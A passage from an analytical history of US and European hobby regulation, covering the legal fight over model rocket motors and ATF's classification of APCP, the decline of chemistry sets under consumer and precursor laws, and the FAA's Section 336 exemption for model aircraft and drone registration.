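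With a national code, the association did not have to start again in every state. Some states adopted all NFPA codes automatically, while others needed a new law or left the decision to cities and counties. By 2014, the National Association of Rocketry's *Sport Rocketry* could report that the hobby was legal in all 50 states. In California, where motors were once confiscated, the Orange County Fire Authority now requires no permit for model rockets. Its *Model Rocket Safety* tells flyers to follow the state rules, the NFPA code and the association's own safety code, which gives the hobby's self-regulation official recognition.

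### Federal exemptions for small rockets

Federal consumer law bans the sale of children's products that contain dangerous substances. A regulation, 16 CFR 1500.85, exempts certain products, including chemistry sets and model rocket motors.

A motor qualifies only if it ignites electrically, contains no more than 62.5 grams of propellant, and produces less than 80 newton-seconds of total impulse, which is the average thrust multiplied by the burn time. The thrust must last at least a twentieth of a second, which rules out motors that release their energy almost at once. The casing must be paper or a similar non-metallic material that will not break into sharp pieces, and the motor may not carry an explosive warhead.

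The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Exemptions From Classification as Banned Hazardous Substances* (2003) added motors for rocket-powered model cars to the list of exemptions. These motors must also ignite electrically, with the user at least 15 feet away (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

Hobbyists also need a way to have legal motors delivered. Estes' *Summary of Modroc Regulations* (2012) reports that the US Postal Service accepts certain Estes-type motors in surface mail, subject to conditions, because tests showed that they did not endanger staff or other mail in a fire. This exemption was based on the safety of the manufacturer's product rather than on the hobbyist's behaviour.

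The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the rocket's flight. Its rules once exempted rockets weighing up to 16 ounces with up to 4 ounces of propellant, the same limits as in the later safety code. Since 2009 it has divided unmanned amateur rockets into three classes:

| Class | Limits | Main federal flight duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1, model rocket | Up to 125 grams of slow-burning propellant and 1,500 grams in total; paper, wood or breakable plastic, with no substantial metal parts | Fly without creating a hazard; no advance notice |
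| 2, high-power rocket | Any other amateur rocket with up to 40,960 newton-seconds of total impulse | Notify air traffic control; get authorisation to enter controlled airspace |
| 3, advanced high-power rocket | Amateur rockets above the limit for Class 2 | As for Class 2, plus any further conditions the FAA sets |

The FAA's 125-gram limit for Class 1 covers all the propellant in a rocket. It is twice the consumer rule's limit for a children's motor, so a flyer can put two 62.5-gram motors in one model and stay in Class 1.

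The difference led the NFPA to change its own code. NFPA (2010) records a proposal to allow up to 125 grams of propellant in model rocket motors for adults. The pyrotechnics committee argued that a motor's impulse and thrust affect consumer safety but its propellant weight does not. The NFPA accepted the change and kept the 62.5-gram limit for motors sold to younger people.

### How ATF came to regulate larger motors

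In the 1980s and 1990s some adults began flying much larger rockets, often with the Tripoli Rocketry Association, a club for high-power flyers. Many of their motors used ammonium perchlorate composite propellant (APCP), a rubbery solid that produces more thrust for its weight than the black powder in most small motors.

A 1970 law gave ATF, the federal explosives agency, control over anything whose "primary or common purpose" is to "function by explosion". ATF put the rocket propellant APCP on its first list of explosives in 1971 and kept it there. For two decades this made little difference to the hobby, because the agency did not mean to regulate toy rockets. The largest it knew of in the early 1970s used the Estes "D" motor, which produces at most 20 newton-seconds of impulse.

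AeroTech, the leading manufacturer of motors for larger hobby rockets, asked ATF how the law applied to its products. ATF's reply of April 20, 1994 appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Tripoli Rocketry Ass'n v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, & Explosives* (2004). ATF exempted assembled motors as "propellant actuated devices", but not propellant before assembly. It also wrote that AeroTech's products would be exempt if they stayed within 62.5 grams and met the consumer rule's requirements for children's motors.

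AeroTech's president wrote back in May that, on a literal reading, none of the company's motors met all these conditions. Its reload kits, for putting new propellant into a reusable casing, did not meet the construction standards for children's products. ATF answered in June that it had meant every condition to apply. The company had asked for clarification, and ATF's answer could now bring its whole range under the explosives law.

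### The origin of the 62.5-gram line

ATF and the hobbyists gave different accounts of the origin of the 62.5-gram limit. ATF wrote in 2006 that the limit dated from 1981, when the agency exempted "toy propellant devices" with a "small charge" of propellant and decided that "small" meant at most 62.5 grams. The hobby associations' lawsuit alleged that ATF had first applied the limit to sport rockets in its 1994 letters.

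The 1994 letter cites 62.5 grams as the limit in the NFPA's model rocketry code and also requires motors to comply with the consumer rule, which uses the same number. ATF may have used the figure internally in 1981, but its later account does not quote a document from that year. Either way, ATF was requiring adults to get an explosives permit for motors above a limit that the fire code and consumer rule used for small motors.

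ATF also deleted the exemption by accident when it updated its regulations between 1996 and 1998. It removed the words about toy propellant devices and forgot to replace them. It continued to exempt small motors, so for several years millions of legal sales depended on the agency's practice rather than a written rule.

### The lawsuit and the failed bill

In September 1999 NAR and Tripoli asked ATF to remove APCP from its list of explosives. ATF insisted that it could regulate motors above 62.5 grams, and the associations sued in February 2000. They argued that APCP does not function by explosion, that rocket motors were exempt devices in any case, and that ATF had set its limit arbitrarily and without public comment.

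ATF rejected their request that December, relying partly on dictionary definitions. It reasoned that a rocket motor was not a "tool" because it is not handheld, and not a "special mechanized device" because it has no mechanism. It described the motor as little more than propellant in a casing.

In June 2002 Judge Reggie Walton held that ATF's statements on the 62.5-gram limit amounted to a rule, which the agency could not make without giving the public notice and a hearing. ATF opened a formal rulemaking in January 2003 and received about 1,640 comments, about 620 of them on model rockets. Around 500 commenters argued that rocket motors and propellants were not explosives. ATF disagreed and kept the 62.5-gram limit in its final rule of August 2006, which put the small-motor exemption back into writing.

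Congress had meanwhile made the dispute more urgent by passing the Safe Explosives Act in November 2002, after the September 11 attacks. The act required federal permits even for people who bought explosives within their own state, many of whom had not needed one before. High-power flyers now faced background checks and storage rules for motors they had previously bought locally.

Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming introduced a bill in 2003 to exempt hobby rocket propellant by statute. Congress never passed it, and the associations went back to relying on the court. ATF also pointed out that Congress had rewritten the explosives law in 2002 without changing how it treated motors on either side of the 62.5-gram line, and concluded that lawmakers had arguably accepted the exemption as it stood.

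In March 2004, Judge Walton rejected ATF's new reading of the device exemption but accepted that APCP was an explosive. The associations appealed the ruling on APCP.

### Does rocket propellant burn or explode?

The appeal turned on the difference between three ways of releasing chemical energy. A material can burn, deflagrate (burn very fast) or detonate, and ATF treated both deflagration and detonation as explosion. To distinguish them, it quoted a textbook that gave rough speeds for the reaction as it moves through the material:

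- Ordinary burning moves at millimetres a second.
- Deflagration moves at metres a second.
- Detonation moves at more than a kilometre a second.

For the appeal, the associations accepted that a material that deflagrates is an explosive, but they argued that APCP burns too slowly to count as deflagrating. A reference work in ATF's own file listed burn speeds between 3.81 and 101.6 millimetres a second for mixtures containing it.

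In *Tripoli Rocketry Association v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (2006), three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously ruled against ATF. The agency had written that deflagration was "much faster" than ordinary burning, and the court asked whether that meant ten, a hundred or a thousand millimetres a second faster. ATF had not set a minimum speed for deflagration or measured the propellant as hobbyists use it. It admitted it could have run tests but said the law did not require any.

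ATF also argued that fire-safety texts described propellants in general as deflagrating. The judges found nothing in the record showing that all propellants burn at similar speeds. They gave no weight to a statement that the textbook's author made after the lawsuit began. He considered APCP a deflagrating material because its burning can speed up under pressure or confinement, but he still gave no standard for deciding when something deflagrates.

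Confinement is relevant to bombs, since a sealed container can make a fast-burning material far more dangerous. But the legal test is a material's primary or common purpose, and the associations said APCP had no known use except propelling rockets. They also noted that petrol and cleaning solvents burn at similar speeds and are not on ATF's list. ATF's worry about misuse was reasonable, but the statute did not allow it to classify a material on that basis alone.

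The court sent the question of whether APCP was an explosive back to ATF for a better explanation and left the classification in force. It did not rule that APCP was harmless, or even that it was not an explosive. A week later, ATF's *Hobby Rocket Motors Questions and Answers Update* (2006) told flyers that the permit rules still applied.

In *Joint Statement on BATF Litigation*, Bundick and Good (2006) reported that the associations had tests showing burning speeds of 0.13 to 0.50 inches (about 3 to 13 millimetres) a second. The associations asked members for more data and for donations to the legal fund. They also quoted Senator Enzi, who hoped that rocket flyers would one day have the same freedom as "rock collectors and scrap-bookers".

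### The rules of 2006 and 2009

ATF ran its own tests and confirmed the classification in October 2006, this time specifying a minimum speed for deflagration. One commenter on a related rule wrote that ATF had measured APCP burning at about 36 to 143 millimetres a second and that ordinary bond paper burned at 4 to 56, so the two ranges overlap if those figures are right.

The related rule concerned the other exemption from the explosives law, the one for propellant actuated devices. In August 2006, on the day it published its 62.5-gram rule, ATF proposed excluding hobby rocket motors of every size from that exemption. Commenters objected that the agency exempted nail guns and airbags, whose propellant charges, like rocket motors, do nothing until someone installs them. ATF replied that it was not reviewing those products, which left the comparison largely unanswered. It adopted the exclusion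 in January 2009.

Two months later the exclusion no longer mattered for composite motors, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled the classification of APCP as an explosive on March 16 in *Tripoli Rocketry Association v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009). Judge Walton found that the associations had submitted evidence that the propellant could burn more slowly than ATF's own minimum for deflagration. The agency had dismissed this evidence without explaining why.

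The judge cancelled the classification instead of leaving it in place and sending the case back to ATF again. He did so because the associations had waited nine years, ATF had already had a second chance, and the change did not appear to pose a serious threat to public safety. ATF did not appeal.

The lawsuit victory is much stronger evidence of the hobbyists' influence than the survival of the 62.5-gram exemption, which ATF had defended largely as a way to limit its own workload. Motor manufacturers also gained from the lawsuit, but the hobbyists' associations brought it and supplied the data the judge relied on. However, the associations won because ATF explained its classification badly, and a more careful agency might have kept it.

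### What stayed regulated

In July, ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) confirmed that nobody needed a federal explosives licence or permit to make, buy or transport APCP or motors containing only APCP. ATF's storage and record-keeping rules no longer applied to the propellant or these motors, though the agency encouraged licence holders to keep using secure storage.

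The explosives law still covered black-powder motors above the limit, igniters, safety fuses, and black powder for rocket use. A flyer could therefore buy a large composite motor freely but still need a permit for some of the items used to launch it. State fire laws and FAA flight rules also still applied.

Two single-use motors, one with 60 grams of propellant and one with 65, show the effect of the ruling:

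| Motor | 60 grams | 65 grams |
|---|---|---|
| Composite only, January 2009 | No ATF permit | ATF permit |
| Composite only, after the March 2009 order | No ATF permit | No ATF permit |
| Black powder, before and after the order | No ATF permit | ATF permit |

Before the order, a hobbyist could buy a motor with 60 grams of composite propellant without a background check, but a motor with five grams more required one. The order made the exemption for the smaller motor unnecessary, because ATF could no longer treat the propellant as an explosive.

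Under the consumer rule, the 65-gram motor is still too heavy for the children's exemption. The 60-gram composite motor would probably fail too, because composite propellant typically produces about two newton-seconds per gram, or about 120 in total, and the limit is 80. An adult can fly either motor in a Class 1 rocket if the rocket meets the FAA's other limits. A rocket with two of the 60-gram motors would stay within the 125-gram limit, but two of the 65-gram motors would put it in Class 2.

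### Certification as an argument

NAR and Tripoli certify high-power flyers at three levels. For Level 1, a member must build and successfully fly a high-power rocket in front of a qualified witness, and may then use motors of up to 640 newton-seconds. Level 2 adds a written test and raises the limit to 5,120 newton-seconds. Level 3 allows the largest motors, and experienced flyers must review the rocket's design before the flight.

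The associations used this system to argue that high-power rocketry did not need ATF supervision. Two days after the deadline for an appeal passed, their presidents, Good and Barber (2009), reminded members in *Joint Statement on the BATFE Litigation* that the certification rules still applied. They asked shops to sell larger motors only to customers with the right certificate, and called strong self-regulation "an essential element in our ability to retain this freedom".

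The argument that certification could replace an explosives permit is convincing about accidents. A certification test flight shows whether someone can build a stable rocket and recover it safely, which a permit does not. NAR also trains safety officers and provides members with $5 million of liability insurance. But ATF was worried about theft and deliberate misuse as well. Its permit process included a background check, whereas certification was never designed to identify people with bad intentions.

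Certification also played no visible part in the court victory. The March 2009 order is about burning speeds and ATF's failure to explain its reasoning, and the judge did not say why he expected no serious threat to safety. Certification may have made the associations look responsible. It was more clearly useful afterwards, when they needed to avoid giving officials and legislators a reason to bring the permits back.

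### The rules in 2026

The fire codes remain the main link between the associations and the law. The NFPA (2026) publishes a new edition of its model rocketry code, NFPA 1122, and a separate code, NFPA 1127, for high-power rocketry. NAR and Tripoli still help write both codes, according to the National Association of Rocketry's *Laws & Regulations*. A rocket always counts as high-power if its motors produce more than 320 newton-seconds or it weighs more than 1,500 grams at lift-off. Under the high-power code, certified flyers must be adults and may buy only motors that match their certification level.

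Most states adopt the codes unchanged, but not always the latest edition. The California Code of Regulations' *Model Rocket Standards and Use* still referred to the 1987 edition of NFPA 1122 in September 2024. Changes that the associations win on the committee, such as the higher limit for adults' motors, do not automatically apply to flyers in California.

The Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Tripoli Safety Code* requires members to follow the code or the law, whichever is stricter. Members can therefore lose some of the freedom they gained in court if the association decides a practice is unsafe.

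Judge Walton's order left ATF free to ask Congress to classify APCP as an explosive, or to do so again itself if it follows the proper procedure. Since then, the agency's lists of explosives have excluded the propellant by name. The exemption for small motors remains in the regulations, and in August 2026 ATF's list of exemptions still included model rocket motors made with APCP or black powder. The APCP motors on that list have needed no exemption since 2009, but the small ones would need it again if ATF restored the old classification.

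## Why did chemistry sets decline although the law exempted them?

When Congress banned hazardous toys in 1966, it directed officials in the same act to exempt chemistry sets. Rocket hobbyists spent nine years in court to free their propellant from the explosives law, but no such fight is recorded for chemistry sets. Manufacturers still removed many of the hazardous chemicals from the sets, and both leading American makers eventually closed. Adults who practised chemistry at home never had a comparable exemption, and governments restricted their supplies one substance at a time.

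### What the sets contained and promised

Chemistry sets developed from the portable laboratories that suppliers had sold to chemists, doctors and students since the 18th century. British firms led the trade until the First World War cut off their supply of German chemicals. According to Distillations' *Chemistry at Play* (2010), a magazine history, the brothers John and Harold Porter founded the Porter Chemical Company in Maryland in 1914 and released their first Chemcraft sets a year later. Their main rival from 1920 was A. C. Gilbert, the inventor of the Erector Set, a popular metal construction toy.

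A typical set had an instruction book, a rack of test tubes, a small balance, an alcohol lamp and chemicals. In the 1950s Porter offered 10 to 15 different sets a year. The smallest had 10 pieces and cost $1, and the largest had more than 100. Porter sold more than a million sets in all, according to The Strong National Museum of Play's *Chemistry set*.

Most of the contents of chemistry sets were harmless, but Smithsonian magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of the Chemistry Set* also lists a deadly poison, radioactive uranium ore and, in glassblowing kits, a blowtorch. The most notorious set was Gilbert's Atomic Energy Lab of 1951, which came with four samples of uranium ore and a Geiger counter. It cost about $350 in 2011 money, according to Collectors Weekly's *Cyanide, Uranium, and Ammonium Nitrate* (2011). The lab sold poorly, and Gilbert stopped making it in 1952, eight years before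 the first of the federal laws that people blame for the decline of chemistry sets.

The companies sold the sets to children as toys and to parents as a first step towards a career. Porter's slogan was "Experimenter Today . . . Scientist Tomorrow", and during the Cold War it became "Porter Science Prepares Young America for World Leadership". Harold Porter ran clubs for owners, with certificates and a monthly newsletter. In 1937 Gilbert offered a $100 prize for the "boy chemist of the year". Sets for girls appeared only in the late 1950s and contained little more than a plastic microscope and some slides.

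### The laws, from 1960 to 2008

The first law, the Federal Hazardous Substances Labeling Act of July 1960 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 86-613*), required hazardous household products to carry the seller's name, the name of the substance and suitable warnings. James Goddard, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), later described it to senators as "simply, a labeling law".

Both magazine histories say that manufacturers took acids and alcohol lamps out of their sets after this act. The act did not ban either item from a properly labelled set, but it created a problem for anyone selling chemicals to children, because one of the standard warnings was "Keep out of the reach of children". Goddard told the senators that it made no sense to put this warning on a toy.

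His solution was a ban on hazardous toys, which U.S. Congress' *Child Protection Act of 1966* (1966) introduced that November. The act banned any children's article containing a hazardous substance that a child could get at. But it required the government to exempt articles "such as chemical sets" that needed the substance to work, provided they carried adequate directions and warnings and were intended for users old enough to follow them. The act also let manufacturers of legal children's products replace the "keep out of reach" warning with directions for protecting children from the hazard.

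The word "shall" required officials to make an exemption, and nobody seems to have lobbied for it in public. The Senate Committee on Commerce's hearing record, *The Child Protection Act of 1966* (1966), shows that the exemption was in the bill when its sponsor introduced it. The Senate then tightened it by adding the requirement for adequate directions. Most of the witnesses were federal officials, and the witness list includes no chemistry-set maker or hobby group.

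The contents list of the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Child Safety Act and Personnel Training* (1966) includes drug companies, glassmakers and chemical manufacturers, but not Porter or Gilbert, who may have spoken privately to the bill's drafters. By contrast, a fireworks manufacturer wrote to the committee. The original bill did not exempt fireworks, and the Senate added an exemption for common fireworks after the question came up.

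The 1969 toy act extended the FDA's power to ban toys to cover electrical, mechanical and thermal hazards. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site that uses government records, home chemistry sets were among the risky products that had drawn complaints since the war. The chairman of a national safety commission gave Congress seven pages of examples of dangerous toys, with 80 comments from the public. The chemistry-set exemption concerned hazardous substances, so it less clearly protected sets with a hot lamp or a glass tube that might break.

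In 1972 Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which took over the regulation of hazardous toys from the FDA. Distillations criticizes the change because manufacturers now had to answer to "commissioners untrained in science". But the CPSC kept the exemption for chemistry sets and published it in September 1973 in 16 CFR 1500.85, the regulation that also covers small rocket motors. It exempts "Chemistry sets and other science education sets intended primarily for juveniles", along with replacement parts, if they carry the required labels. Unlike the exemption for rocket motors, this one sets no weight limit. A separate line exempts laboratory chemicals intended and used for education.

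Both histories also cite the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 as a cause, though neither names a chemical that the law removed from a set. The last major change was the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which required safety tests for products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under. By then the large American chemistry-set makers had been gone for decades. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §1261* shows that the exemption is still in the US Code.

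### Which explanations have evidence?

The timing suggests the law had some effect. Manufacturers weakened their sets soon after the 1960 act, and the instruction booklets eventually shrank from more than 100 pages to 25 or 30. Rosie Cook, a curator of one of the largest collections of chemistry sets, told Smithsonian magazine that the sets' decline was "almost an unintended consequence" of consumer protection laws.

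However, later manufacturers found that the law allowed much more than the weakened sets contained. Around 2010, Thames & Kosmos was selling a $240 set with 387 experiments, real glassware and many of the chemicals needed, though not hydrochloric or sulfuric acid. If a company could sell that set under the 2008 act, the laws of the 1960s and 1970s can't have made a serious chemistry set impossible.

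The closures of Gilbert and Porter are also weak evidence that the law caused the decline. Gilbert went out of business in 1967, a year after Congress passed the exemption and before either the 1969 toy act or the CPSC existed. It also made Erector Sets and model trains, so we can learn little from its failure about demand for chemistry sets in particular. Porter lasted until 1984. John Tyler, a collector who wrote a history of Chemcraft, told Chemistry World that both companies lost direction when their founders died, Gilbert in 1961 and Harold Porter in 1963. The toy-train company Lionel had bought Chemcraft in 1961.

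Tyler also blames a series of high-profile lawsuits in the 1970s, but the article doesn't name any. Two court cases from the period show why a supplier might have worried, although neither involved a home chemistry set. In 1974 Judge Ditter considered whether a chemical manufacturer was liable for an explosion that had killed or injured six children. In a 1976 Pennsylvania case before Judge Franciosa, a student injured in an accident during a high school experiment sued numerous defendants. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible explanation, but it needs better evidence, such as a manufacturer's insurance bills or a decision to drop a product on legal advice.

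There is much more evidence that attitudes changed. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) made pesticides a public issue, and the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Newspapers that had once advertised new sets began to warn parents about them. By the mid-1960s, both Gilbert and Chemcraft were labeling their boxes to assure parents that the chemicals were non-toxic and non-explosive. The companies evidently thought parents wanted this, since the law did not require a set to be free of toxic chemicals.

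The effect of attitudes is hard to separate from that of legislation, because the same worried parents bought the toys and complained to Congress. But attitudes help explain why the sets partly recovered. Manufacturers brought chemistry sets back in the late 1980s as public interest in science revived, although Congress had not repealed any of the safety laws. Most of the new sets were much tamer. A Smithsonian-branded set from 1992 was advertised as "the safest chemistry set made", and one on sale in 2011 was advertised with "60 Fun Activities With No Chemicals".

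There is little evidence that retailers caused the decline. Woolworth's helped make Chemcraft a national brand, and none of these histories describes a chain refusing to stock chemistry sets. Competition from other toys is a more plausible cause, but mainly for recent years. In WHYY's *Who killed the chemistry set?*, the head of a science charity says a new science toy has to compete with children's electronic devices, but the museum director in the same story dates the decline to the 1960s, long before those devices existed.

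The best-supported account is that manufacturers removed the more hazardous contents in response to the labelling law and anxious parents, and that children found the weaker sets less interesting. The exemption could not prevent this because it allowed companies to sell chemistry sets but did not require them to, so a company that expected complaints, lawsuits or poor sales could stop. The histories do not give yearly sales, so we cannot use them to calculate how much each cause contributed.

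### The case against United Nuclear

Adults could buy chemicals separately, but the law on hazardous products also affected the companies that sold them. United Nuclear, a small company in New Mexico, sold chemicals and scientific supplies to the public. In 2006 the CPSC took legal action against it for selling chemicals and parts used to make illegal fireworks.

The company asked the public for donations of $25 to $1,000. It said that the agency wanted to "ban the public from all access to chemicals", and that this would end home chemistry, model rocketry and amateur fireworks. Consumerist's *The CSPC Hates Kids’ Chemistry Sets* quoted the appeal and took the company's side, presenting the case as an attack on a ten-year-old's science project.

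The case ended much more narrowly, with United Nuclear pleading guilty to three criminal counts of selling banned hazardous substances or helping others to do so. In July 2007 a federal magistrate judge fined it $7,500 and put it on probation for three years. The fireworks in the case included M-80s, large firecrackers that federal law bans. The regulation that exempts chemistry sets also exempts firecrackers, but only if they contain no more than 50 milligrams of explosive mixture.

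The company, its founder and an accountant also agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The Consumer Product Safety Commission summarises its terms:

- a permanent limit on the amount of fireworks-related chemicals the company could sell
- a ban on its sales of fuses, tubes and end caps
- the destruction of its remaining stock of these parts and of certain chemicals

The decree did not apply to the public, and it allowed United Nuclear to keep selling other chemicals. It also left chemistry sets and factory-made rocket motors legal. The appeal was badly wrong about the scope of the case.

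Hobbyists still had a reasonable complaint, because a limit on the seller applied to every customer, including people who had no interest in fireworks. Fuses, tubes and end caps are obvious firework parts, but many of the chemicals used in fireworks have other uses. Those customers also had no say in the decree, because the agency negotiated it with the company, whereas rocket flyers had been able to comment on ATF's rules. In the same year the CPSC won a court case against another supplier, Firefox Enterprises, so other companies had good reason to worry about similar orders.

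### Drug laws and glassware

American drug laws added another set of restrictions. In 1988 Congress passed the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which made sellers keep records of certain chemicals that people could use to make illegal drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration maintains the lists. (Collectors Weekly wrongly gives this job to the FBI.)

Iodine is an example of how such a rule affects hobbyists. In 2007 the agency moved it to the more tightly controlled of its two lists and removed the threshold that had exempted small sales. Sellers now had to register with the agency, verify customers' identities and keep records, even for a single small bottle. Weak solutions, such as ordinary antiseptics, stayed exempt. A private person could still legally buy iodine for a harmless experiment, but the seller had to meet the same requirements whatever the buyer's purpose, so a shop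 with only a few such customers had little reason to register.

Some states also restricted equipment. For decades Texas required a permit to buy some laboratory apparatus, because illegal drug-makers used it too. The list included the Erlenmeyer flask, the conical flask found in almost every school laboratory. A flask is a much worse proxy for drug-making than a rare chemical, because it has many other uses and a buyer can use a kitchen jar instead. Texas abolished the permit in 2019.

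Suppliers can restrict sales more than the law requires. One reader of Collectors Weekly wrote that chemical companies would sell only to businesses and schools because they feared liability, so he could not buy a common alcohol for preparing microscope slides. This is one person's experience, but an exemption for the buyer would not solve the problem he describes.

### Private buyers in Europe

The European Union restricts private buyers directly. Since February 2021, its Regulation 2019/1148 has barred members of the general public from buying, possessing or using certain explosives precursors (chemicals that can be used to make explosives) above a stated concentration. The regulation defines a member of the general public as someone acting for purposes unconnected with a trade, business or profession.

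This is very close to the definition of a hobbyist, and it reverses the usual exemption. A business can buy the same chemical for its work, though it must explain the intended use. A private person is banned from buying it because they have no business.

Private buyers need no licence for a restricted chemical up to a threshold concentration. For some chemicals, member states may license them to buy higher concentrations, up to a second threshold. For sulphuric acid, the thresholds are 15% and 40% by weight, so a private buyer needs a licence for a 30% solution and cannot get one for a 50% solution. For other substances, such as chlorates, the regulation does not allow licences.

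An authority that offers licences must consider whether the applicant has a real need, whether a weaker solution or another substance would do, and whether the chemical will be stored safely. It must also look at the applicant's background, including any criminal record. Hobbyists who are simply curious may struggle to show a real need, since they can always experiment with something else. Member states do not have to offer licences, and Germany does not. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

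In Great Britain, the Poisons Act 1972 requires a private person to hold a Home Office licence to import, buy, possess or use a regulated explosives precursor or poison. When licensing of precursors began in 2014, a licence cost £39.50 and lasted up to three years. Applicants must say which substances they want and why, and sellers must check the licence and photo identification before each sale. Anyone who possesses a regulated substance without a licence risks up to two years in prison.

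In October 2023 the British government added hydrochloric acid above 10% to the list, which already included sulphuric acid above 15%. American manufacturers had taken both acids out of children's chemistry sets half a century earlier. Adults in Britain now need a licence to keep either acid at home above those strengths. This leaves hobbyists a legal route, but they must explain a private interest to the police and the Home Office, and some will probably decide that the experiment is not worth it.

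### Who spoke for home chemists?

Home chemists had no equivalent of the American Radio Relay League or the National Association of Rocketry. One reason may be that they could work alone. Radio amateurs, by contrast, had to share wavelengths, and rocket flyers needed a large field and people to watch the launch, so both groups had a use for clubs long before they needed lobbyists.

Porter had organised thousands of young chemists, but for commercial reasons. Its club magazine was largely a catalogue of more chemicals. The members were also children, who would leave the hobby or become professional chemists with laboratories at work. When the company closed, no independent adult association existed to take over.

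Chemistry hobbyists would also have struggled to set up recognised self-regulation. The rocketry association could test a motor and certify every motor of that type as safe. But a bottle of acid may be safe in one experiment and dangerous in another, and an association cannot inspect every home experiment. Supply rules also made it harder for hobbyists to organise, because each rule covered only a few substances or pieces of equipment. A rule on iodine affected different people from a rule on flasks, and no single bill ever threatened the whole hobby.

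That left sellers to make the case. United Nuclear had a direct financial interest in its appeal and also had to defend its own sales, so it was a poor representative for people who wanted to buy chemicals for other reasons.

A dispute in 2010 is a partial exception. The 2008 act required the CPSC to decide which products counted as children's products and therefore needed safety tests. A coalition of companies called the Hands On Science Partnership asked the agency to exempt paper clips, rulers and similar items in classroom science kits. The companies argued that these items were harmless, that shops sold them separately without tests, and that testing would cost far more than the materials were worth. They warned that they might have to stop making kits for younger children.

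Kerr (2010), in *Kids' science kits may take hit from safety ruling*, reported for the Associated Press that the commission refused to include the exemption in its guidance, which it approved by three votes to two. Its chairman, Inez Tenenbaum, said that "there is nothing in this rule that bans science kits". The Consumer Federation of America sympathised with the companies over the cost but insisted on the tests.

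Hobbyists noticed the dispute. Make:'s *“Children’s product” ruling could impact edu science kits* mocked the idea of testing a kit of table salt and potting soil, and one reader pointed out that chemistry sets were specifically exempt. That exemption had not settled the argument over paper clips, because they are not hazardous chemicals. The coalition was better organised than home chemists had ever been, but it represented companies that sold to schools, and it still could not win a third vote.

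## Why did model aircraft flyers lose the exemption Congress gave them?

Unlike home chemists, model aircraft flyers had an association to speak for them, the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), founded in 1936. In 2012 Congress forbade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make new rules for their hobby, a protection that rocket flyers and radio amateurs never had. Congress repealed the ban in 2018. By then AMA's members were a minority of the people flying small aircraft for fun, and airlines, commercial drone companies and the FAA wanted rules for everyone.

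### Three decades of voluntary guidance

In June 1981 the FAA published a page of advice for model flyers, Advisory Circular 91-57. It suggested that they stay below 400 feet, choose sites away from populated areas, give way to full-size aircraft and tell an airport before flying within three miles of it. Nobody had to follow it, as Judge Brett Kavanaugh noted in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017), a case about a later, stricter rule.

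AMA's own safety code had more force, because members who ignored it could lose their liability insurance and their place at the club field. The code also reached most of the people who needed it. A traditional model took weeks to build and crashed easily, so beginners usually joined a club to find an instructor and somewhere to fly.

In 2007 the FAA announced that commercial drones had to follow mandatory rules. It left model flyers under the 1981 advice.

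### Section 336

The FAA began preparing a rule for small drones in 2008, and AMA feared it would restrict model aircraft too. In 2009, an advisory committee recommended that the FAA exempt people who flew under an accepted association's standards and set limits for everyone else. AMA wanted a firmer guarantee, so it went to Congress. Its members wrote to their representatives, and in 2011 Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma, a pilot, added an exemption to the Senate's aviation bill.

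President Obama signed the final act in February 2012. Section 336 stated that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The act defined a model aircraft as an unmanned aircraft that someone flew for recreation and kept in sight.

The ban on new rules covered only flyers who followed the safety guidelines of a nationwide "community-based organization", gave way to manned aircraft, and notified an airport before flying within five miles of it. The model aircraft could weigh no more than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) unless such a group had inspected and approved it. The FAA could still punish anyone who endangered other aircraft.

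The AMA can more credibly claim credit for this exemption than most hobby associations can for their victories. It was the only organisation that clearly fitted the act's description, and no richer industry needed the exemption. There was also little opposition to it. Hardly anyone could legally fly a drone for business in 2012, and the companies that hoped to do so were more interested in another part of the act, which required the FAA to open the airspace to them by 2015.

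The FAA soon interpreted the exemption narrowly. In June 2014 it said that people who flew by watching a live video feed through goggles were not keeping the aircraft in sight, so Section 336 did not cover them. The AMA challenged this interpretation in court.

### Cheap drones and new flyers

In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone with four propellers that cost $679. It used satellite positioning to hover in place when the user let go of the controls. Later versions had a built-in camera. A buyer could fly one on the first day without an instructor, a runway or a club, and so might never come across AMA's code. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill*, many new users assumed that Section 336 covered them and did not follow AMA's procedures.

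Several incidents then alarmed officials:

- In March 2014 an airline pilot reported nearly hitting a small camouflage-painted aircraft at about 2,300 feet near Tallahassee, Florida. The pilot's description sounded more like a traditional model jet than a camera drone.
- In January 2015 an off-duty government employee lost control of a Phantom, which crashed on the White House lawn.
- In July 2015 firefighting aircraft in southern California had to hold back because of drones while a wildfire burned cars on a motorway.

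Pilots reported 238 drone sightings to the FAA in 2014 and more than 650 in about the first seven months of 2015. The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) examined 764 reports and found that only 27 described a near miss. The AMA's objection did not slow the FAA, which expected huge drone sales that Christmas.

### Registration and the 250-gram line

In October 2015 the government announced that it would make drone owners register, and it gave a task force about a month to work out how. The task force, which included the AMA, drone makers, large retailers and pilots' groups, had to decide which aircraft were too light to need registration.

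The task force assumed that an impact of about 80 joules would kill the person it hit 30% of the time. A 250-gram drone falling at 25 metres a second has roughly that much energy:

½ × 0.25 × 25² ≈ 78 joules

It then estimated how often such a drone would kill someone on the ground. It assumed one failure in every 100 flight hours, a crowded area with 0.0039 people per square metre, one person in five out in the open, and a drone that would hit anyone within an area of 0.02 square metres:

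0.01 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour

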